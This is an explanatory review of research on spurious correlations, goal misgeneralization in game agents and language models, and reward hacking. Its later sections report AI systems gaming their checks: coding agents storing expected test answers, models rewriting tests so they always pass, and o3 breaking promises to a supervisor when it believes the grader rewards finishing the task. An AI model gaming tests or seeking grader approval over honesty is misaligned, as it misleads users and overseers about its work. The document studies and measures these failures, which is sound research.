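Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test how well models spot tumours at a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were all about 95 per cent accurate in training conditions scored between about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and 95 per cent at the new hospital.

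In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same images to retrain only the last layer of each of ten networks, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. This inverse relationship became obvious when they also trained versions that had to rely on different features from one another. It disappeared when they plotted only the models trained for ten passes, from all ten networks together. Earlier studies could easily have missed it by plotting models this way. The inverse relationship also appeared to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

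The birds table shows how both findings can be right. Improving shape recognition from 80 to 90 per cent raises accuracy everywhere. Using the background as well raises accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent in training conditions but lowers it from 90 to 78 per cent where half the backgrounds match. A plot of many models will slope upward if they differ mostly in general skill, and downward if they differ mostly in how much they use the background. Miller and colleagues varied size, design and training data, which probably changed skill most. Teney and colleagues kept the underlying network fixed, so differences in which features the models relied on were easier to see.

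A classifier that relies on the background still does well in a new environment if backgrounds match the labels as they did in training. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) identified the conditions under which a change of environment exposes reliance on spurious features. They showed that under those conditions, models' accuracy in the new environment no longer rises in a straight line with their accuracy in the old one. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the straight line, so finding it on such a benchmark is weak evidence that models ignore spurious features.

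#### Mislabelled data

Errors in the training labels can also make models with higher accuracy in training conditions less accurate elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With clean labels, accuracy in training conditions and accuracy elsewhere rose together. When many labels were wrong and training continued until the networks had memorised them all, the relationship became negative. When training stopped before that point, it was still positive but weaker. In these experiments, the reversal occurred only with both wrong labels and the spurious link between region and label.

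A network has to use irrelevant details of a mislabelled image to memorise its wrong label. Each detail has a small effect on the score, but a change of environment can shift many of them at once. Suppose a correct answer has a margin of 2, and each irrelevant detail changes the margin by −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten such details, the answer flips about 15 per cent of the time. With 100, it flips more than 99 per cent of the time, because the average shifts add up faster than the random variation around them. In a simplified version of the experiment, more data made the problem worse, since a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

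#### Downward slopes hidden in an average

Models that are more accurate in training conditions can also be more accurate on a new test set overall, yet less accurate on most of its images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. Across all 71,433 test images, accuracy in training conditions and accuracy at the new site had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60, so accuracy on the remaining images must have risen steeply enough to outweigh the decline. Models that were more accurate overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

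A search for downward slopes can find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the slope with another. Random subsets kept the upward slope, and subsets of the hardest images had almost no slope, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the downward slopes. The largest subset with a clearly downward slope ranged from about three-quarters of the X-rays to 6 per cent of a benchmark that shifts from photographs and paintings to sketches.

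It is less clear which spurious features are responsible. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in medical devices, among other things, but automatic descriptions of the subsets of ordinary photographs were unreliable. People may be unable to see some features. Salaudeen and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray by means nobody has yet identified.

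### What removing spurious features achieves and costs

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) tries to remove spurious features without anyone having to identify them. It needs training data from at least two environments in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs. Suppose a shortcut predicts the right label 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, while a genuine feature is right 80 per cent of the time in both. The best weight for a feature that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). For the shortcut this is 0.85 in one environment and 2.20 in the other, so no single weight is best in both. For the genuine feature it is 1.39 in both. Standard training pools the data, and the two features then look equally good because each is right 80 per cent of the time.

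The usual version of IRM minimises

Σ [ Rₑ + λ · (dRₑ/dw)² ],

where the sum runs over the environments, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w multiplies all of the classifier's scores. The derivative is for w = 1. If making the scores more or less extreme would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the classifier pays a penalty. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

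Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this on three kinds of text: book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts of three types, using the label itself, a common cause or selection, and then reversed each shortcut for the final test. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for telling thrillers from romances by their plots:

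| Source of the shortcut | Standard, training conditions | IRM, training conditions | Standard, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| A common cause | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

Across all nine combinations of text and shortcut, IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points of accuracy when the shortcut reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in training conditions. If the shortcut will either hold or reverse completely, IRM has the higher expected accuracy once the chance of reversal exceeds a threshold that ranges from 4 per cent in the most favourable combination to 36 per cent in the least favourable. Real changes are often milder than a complete reversal, which would raise these thresholds.

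Shortcuts that nobody planted were harder to remove completely. Grunenwald and colleagues used biographies in which gender correlated with profession, and reversed the correlation for the test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43 to 79 per cent. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8 to 47 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. Classifiers trained the standard way relied on gender most when the two professions were similar, probably because the rest of the biography then did less to distinguish them.

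In another test they added actors' names to film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly to good ones and Adam Sandler mostly to bad ones. After standard training, a misleading name cut accuracy from 76 to 57 per cent. With a strong IRM penalty, accuracy fell only from 72 to 67 per cent, but it was also lower on the original reviews, perhaps because the names carry some real information from the language model's earlier training. All these experiments kept the language model fixed and trained only a final layer. A network with more trainable parameters may reach a low penalty without becoming more robust.

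#### When removal can be learned

IRM cannot help if the environments are too much alike. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified model with normally distributed features. If the spurious correlations are equally strong in every environment, no amount of data reveals which features are stable. Otherwise, under further conditions, the amount of data needed from each environment grows in proportion to

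k(d − k) / (m · γ²),

where k of the d dimensions are stable, m is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious correlations differ between them. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

Finding the stable feature may be impractical even with enough data. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find it from a reasonable number of examples, but no fast algorithm could if another problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, and many real datasets have structure that makes the search easier. In small simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

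In one set of Waterbirds experiments, removing a shared bias from the data raised worst-group accuracy more than changing the training method did. When backgrounds strongly favoured one type of bird, worst-group accuracy was 68 per cent with standard training, 74 per cent with IRM and 79 per cent with a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group. When the researchers removed the shared bias, standard training reached 84 per cent.

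The right remedy also depends on what causes the correlation. When a rating shapes the text of a film review, Veitch and colleagues require predictions to be independent of genre among films with the same rating. When the text causes "helpful" votes and a common cause links votes to tone, predictions should be independent of tone altogether. Using the wrong condition can leave the shortcut in place or discard useful information.

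Checking whether a remedy worked is difficult when mismatched cases are rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores consistently overstated how well corrected models did on test data, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. A validation set might contain only two examples from a minority group. A model that guesses between two labels has a one in four chance of getting both right, so anyone who tries many settings is likely to find one that appears to work.

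### Larger pretrained models

The line and its first exceptions came from older models, most of them trained or fine-tuned for a single task. Pretraining on far more varied data might have made spurious features less of a problem. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which handle images and text together, on the images they had selected. Accuracy on those images rose with accuracy in the original training conditions, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. Nobody had trained these models specifically on the original hospitals or cameras, so the models had not learned a shortcut specific to those settings that could reverse elsewhere, and some models may have seen all of the images before.

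*SpurAudio* (2026), by Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, builds a new shortcut into its test and reports less reassuring results. It mixes sounds such as coughing with quieter, unrelated background noise. A model gets one or five labelled examples of each sound and then has to recognise new ones. With so few examples, the background predicts the label as consistently as the sound does. Many methods did well when the backgrounds stayed the same and much worse when they changed, and large pretrained audio models had the same weakness.

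Fine-tuning can reduce errors on some images and increase them on others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on rising proportions of images in which the usual shortcut fails. The models improved on kinds of shortcuts that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but got worse on ordinary images.

Language models can also come to rely more on weaker predictors as they reason. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from details of their daily lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When the researchers made models reason for longer without worked examples, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini shifted towards features such as sleep and stress and became less accurate, whereas Qwen3-32B improved. When the models chose how long to reason, most showed no clear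 trend.

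## Agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on the background mislabels some photographs, but an agent with the wrong goal can do more damage because it uses everything it has learned to reach that goal. An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward was correct throughout training, as it was for the sphere-visiting agent. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they produce the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which one the agent has learned.

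Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under all the training conditions. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is fully capable under those conditions, it may return one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. In their example, a developer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's opinion therefore earn the same reward in training. The two predictions differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

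The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, because it assumes a training method that doesn't favor any agent over another that is equally good. Real training methods have *inductive biases*, which are tendencies to reach some solutions more easily than others. These biases come from the network's design and the training algorithm. When the reward doesn't separate two goals, inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent learns.

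*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 79 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to turn statements into questions. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb turns "My friend has left" into "Has my friend left?" For "My friend who can swim has left", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can my friend who swim has left?" The training data contained only sentences on which the two rules agree, and all 79 networks learned those perfectly. On sentences where the rules differ, the networks fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

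### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure with game-playing agents. They adapted simple video games in which a program generates endless new levels. This variety matters because an agent trained on a few fixed levels tends to memorise a sequence of moves and then fail on other levels.

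In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Changing only 2 per cent of the levels made agents miss the coin far less often, and changing more helped further. The original levels had varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to get past obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

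Similarly, in a maze game, an agent playing a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large, so a proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly for an agent to learn it.

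In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines, and the training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the edge of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys more easily because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

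Showing that an agent has the wrong goal is easier than identifying the goal it has. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour, so the researchers tested them by making the wall passable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the estimates from the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not significantly change them, so two parts of the agent had learned different proxies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but the passable-wall result fits "move right" better.

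### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have stopped working. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing how probable it is, given the agent's path, that it was pursuing some goal or following a fixed routine without one. They count a case as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and pursuit of a goal is the more probable explanation. In a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal to a policy that always went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised a route and then got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

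In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues give a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, so that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal, though it need not represent that goal internally. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck, but it lost few points. When it followed the anti-expert, it scored far worse than a policy that moved at random.

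In some of Shah and colleagues' cases, the agent's own success changed its situation. One agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained it in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested it in games of 200. In the longer games, it usually destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in games of 100 steps had seen levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

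Another agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so it couldn't learn from experience whether the goal was to chop quickly or sustainably. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees. In a version where an empty forest never regrew, it could not recover.

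The same thing happened with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model asks for each unknown value and then answers. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?"

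Shah and colleagues are less sure that goal misgeneralization explains why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from questions where that was harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such advice. In that case the reward was wrong, and this isn't goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

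### Training where the agent has most to gain

Changing two per cent of the levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but the designers knew which levels to change. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a training method that finds such levels without the designers specifying the proxy.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than C below the best possible. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a fraction α of levels are C-distinguishing during training, and a larger fraction β are C-distinguishing once the agent is in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

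Ordinary training maximises average reward, and rare levels hardly affect an average. Suppose the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, with α at 1 per cent, β at 90 per cent and C at 0.5. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on one training level in 100, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum could therefore stop at this policy. In use, the policy can lose more than 0.45 per level on average (0.9 × 0.5). The theorem doesn't model inductive bias, so it shows only that training can end this way.

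Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising *regret* instead. A policy's regret on a level is the highest reward any policy could earn there minus the reward it earns. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. The aim, called *minimax regret*, is to make the policy's worst-case regret as small as possible. In their basic model, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε loses at most ε of the best possible reward on average under any mix of levels, including mixes that never occurred in training.

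An adversary that only sought low rewards would not give this guarantee. It could choose mazes with the cheese walled off. Every policy earns nothing in these mazes, so regret is zero and the agent has nothing to learn.

Regret-based training samples new levels, stores those with the highest regret, and trains on them repeatedly. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000, and the agent runs to the corner regardless. Ordinary training presents such mazes only that often. Under regret-based training, once the agent reaches the corner reliably, mazes with the cheese in the corner have almost no regret, so the rare ones accumulate in the store until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

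Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1 per cent. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the true goal once 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It stayed robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

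That exact calculation requires a program that can solve each level, which is usually unavailable. A more realistic version estimates the best possible reward as the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. In the keys-and-chests game, the strongest method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the agent rarely does well on them by luck. The estimate is then too low, and the adversary skips these levels, which the agent most needs to train on.

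The methods also fail if training never produces a distinguishing level and the edits can't create one. They require a correct reward on these rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

### Goals learned one after another

Developers train language models in several stages with different objectives, so the last objective may not be the only one that shapes behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 298 maze agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and most then learned to reach a different one. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

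The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs not used to calculate them. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses of any colour, while one trained on red diamonds mostly preferred red objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, although both studies used the same training algorithm. An inductive bias measured in one game may therefore not hold in another.

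Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level and then stops. Suppose that level is 1, all values start at 0, and the agent learns equally fast about every feature:

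| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up preferring a blue diamond to a blue cross, although its most recent training was on crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A cue that already predicts food reduces what the animal learns about a new cue presented with it.

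In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Given only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicted which of two objects the agent preferred in 87.7 per cent of cases, excluding near ties. Using only the last stage of training reduced accuracy to 77.3 per cent, but ignoring the order of the stages reduced it only to 87.1 per cent. What an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order of training, although order made a clear difference when the two goals shared a feature.

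These figures come from the same data that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but its error rose only slightly on training histories they had held out. On a stricter measure, which leaves out runs in which the agent reached neither object, the model was right 79.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for the last stage alone.

### Language models trained on coinciding objectives

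Researchers can train hundreds of small game agents and change one thing at a time. Their experiments show that an agent may not learn the intended goal even with a correct reward and varied levels. But they are weak evidence about which goal a language model will learn. The game agents started with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal from text about what people want, which could make the intended goal easier to learn. With the same knowledge, it could also learn proxies that a maze agent cannot represent, such as the opinion of whoever grades its answers.

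A close equivalent of the coin experiment comes from Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Then they shuffled the options. These are results for two of the models, in per cent:

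| Model | Accuracy, trained on shuffled options | Accuracy, trained with answer always A | Chose A, trained on shuffled options | Chose A, trained with answer always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 67 | 26 | 33 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82 | 31 | 26 | 94 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models (7 and 14 billion parameters) mostly didn't use the shortcut, but the Llama model of similar size did, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

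Some models kept their mathematical skill, working out the right number in their written reasoning, but then chose A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a language model judge found this in 66 per cent of answers, while a simpler check of the last number in the reasoning found it in 19 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods found almost none when the same model was trained on shuffled options.

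The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in subjects such as biology and logic, the smaller Qwen2.5 model in the table chose A at least 72 per cent of the time, compared with at most 32 per cent after training on shuffled options. In a question with one harmful option and one honest one, it chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was A and never when it was B. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models on shuffled options for another 200 steps. Some recovered on mathematics, but two of the three runs of this Qwen2.5 model still chose A on about 84 per cent of the other questions.

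More varied training can sometimes help even when no training example distinguishes the intended behaviour from a shortcut. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that could do well in training either by applying an abstract rule or by learning which role each token usually played. The test reversed those roles. When the association between token and role was perfect in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, while those with a larger vocabulary passed. This is plausibly because a larger vocabulary makes the associations harder to memorise, so the rule becomes the easier solution.

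In these experiments the researchers knew the shortcut and could build a test that exposed it. Such a test is harder to build when the proxy is the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, note that a model seeking approval behaves exactly like one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So they changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to its supervisor.

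The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The comparison between copies matters more than either figure alone, because documents about honesty may make any model more honest. Across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader's preferences also tended to rise during training, though the amount varied by test. Sensitivity to differences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

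Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training may not remove this proxy. A model that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward in every situation, including those where the grader is mistaken. Minimax-regret training would have the same problem if it calculated regret from the grader's scores, because this model would have zero regret on every level the adversary could choose.

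## Whether the gap grows as models become more capable

Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more sensitive to its grader's preferences as training went on. If the same happens across generations of models, the gap between proxy and target should grow as models improve. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect this in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A score reduces everything people want to one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same mark, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one that the grader accepts. A stronger model is better at finding whichever behaviour earns the mark with the least effort. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe has a similar implication, because in their model only a capable agent can do great harm.

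There is also good reason to expect the gap to shrink as models become more capable. A stronger model can do the task properly more often, so it has less need of a shortcut.

Both effects can operate at once. Suppose a model takes a shortcut only on tasks it cannot solve properly, and that shortcuts are as easy to find on those tasks as on any others. Its rate of hacking is then the share of tasks it cannot solve multiplied by the share on which it can find a shortcut. These figures are invented, in per cent:

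| Model and tasks | Solves properly | Can find a shortcut | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, ordinary tasks | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Medium model, ordinary tasks | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Strong model, ordinary tasks | 90 | 40 | 4 |
| Strong model, harder tasks | 50 | 40 | 20 |

On ordinary tasks, hacking rises from the weak model to the medium one, then falls with the strong one. Comparing only two of the models could therefore suggest that greater capability either increases or reduces hacking. On harder tasks, the strong model hacks more than any of the three did on ordinary ones.

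Under the first expectation, hacking on a fixed set of tasks should become more common as models improve, perhaps suddenly, when a model first becomes able to find a shortcut. Under the second, it should become less common but return when the tasks get harder.

### Sudden falls in simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) is the best-known evidence for the first expectation. They trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose settings that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of actions and the accuracy of observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

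Sometimes the true reward fell suddenly. In one traffic task, where the proxy was again average speed, agents with smaller networks merged their car onto the motorway, but agents with larger networks kept it on the slip road, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example. The average commute got longer as a result. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller networks.

In this task, though, an agent could not get the top score by doing what the designer wanted. Stopping the car raises average speed, so a better optimiser was likely to discover it eventually. In coding tasks, a model can get the top score honestly, because a correct program passes every test. The second expectation may therefore hold for coding, though it was unlikely to hold for the traffic task. Learned reward models are an intermediate case, and experiments with them gave conflicting results on whether larger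 policies overoptimise sooner.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test did both in a single query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking by the gap between pass rates on the two sets of tests.

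All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger ones, as ranked by a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. This supports the second expectation, but less than it seems to. Because the visible scores were all close to 100 per cent, the gap is roughly 100 minus the hidden score. A model that passes 90 per cent of the hidden tests has a gap of about 10 points, and one that passes 60 per cent has a gap of about 40. The finding therefore mostly shows that stronger models write better programs, and it doesn't show that they are less inclined to take shortcuts.

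Zhao and colleagues read the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Most gaps came from features that worked alone but failed together. Such failures can still badly mislead a user who relies on the visible tests. One database program passed all of those tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not handle columns from joined tables.

The gap grew with the size of the program. For each tenfold increase in code, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

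An outer program applied optimisation pressure by asking the agent for successive versions and, in two of the three search methods, favouring the version with the best visible score. On one task, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The same search also produced a version that only stored the expected answers to the visible tests. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

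Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 to 9 points but widened the compiler gap by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when a model can do the work but lacks a signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

### How often agents take shortcuts

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counted shortcuts directly. Thaman gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code, then checked their activity for signs that they had taken answers from files outside the task, skipped required steps or interfered with the measurement. Each job also had a hard variant, with the same shortcuts available but more honest work to do. These are the results for eight of the models, in per cent:

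| Model | Task success | Hacking rate, standard tasks | Hacking rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Capability alone explains little of the variation in hacking rates. OpenAI's models hacked more as they became more successful, while Anthropic's hacked more at first and then hardly at all. Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate but very different hacking rates. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and hacking is only about 0.26, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in such a small sample.

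Training seems to matter more than capability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was only slightly more successful but hacked over 20 times as often. At all four developers, Thaman found higher rates of hacking in the models that relied more on reinforcement learning to reason. The two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. It also doesn't always lead to frequent hacking, because Thaman describes it as part of the training of the Claude 4.5 models, which did not hack often.

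All 13 models hacked more on the hard variants, which typically took 23 steps to complete honestly instead of 12. The samples are small, so the rise from 0 to 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5 would mean little without the same pattern in the other models. Hacking also became more common when Thaman chained tasks together, rising sharply at five tasks. The fifth task is also the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself, so the chain's length may not have caused that jump.

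*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested ten models on 154 hard programming problems, in a workspace where the models could read and edit the tests. It found no significant trend in hacking by release date. Hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but that group contains only four models. Gabor and colleagues also warn that, because the problems stayed the same, hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than decreased.

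### When honest work rarely earns reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked how hacking developed as they trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), on medium and hard programming problems. An attempt earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Wu and Tang deliberately let the models rewrite the tests but never prompted them to.

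In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems, mostly without success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that always passed, and this soon became their main behaviour. Both models went through these three phases in each of five repetitions.

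The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than average. Suppose all the code compiles, honest attempts pass 10 per cent of the time, and half of the attempts to tamper with the tests succeed. Honest attempts then earn 0.8 on average and tampering earns 2.0, so training favours tampering. If honest attempts instead pass 80 per cent of the time, they earn 2.9 on average, and training favours honest work.

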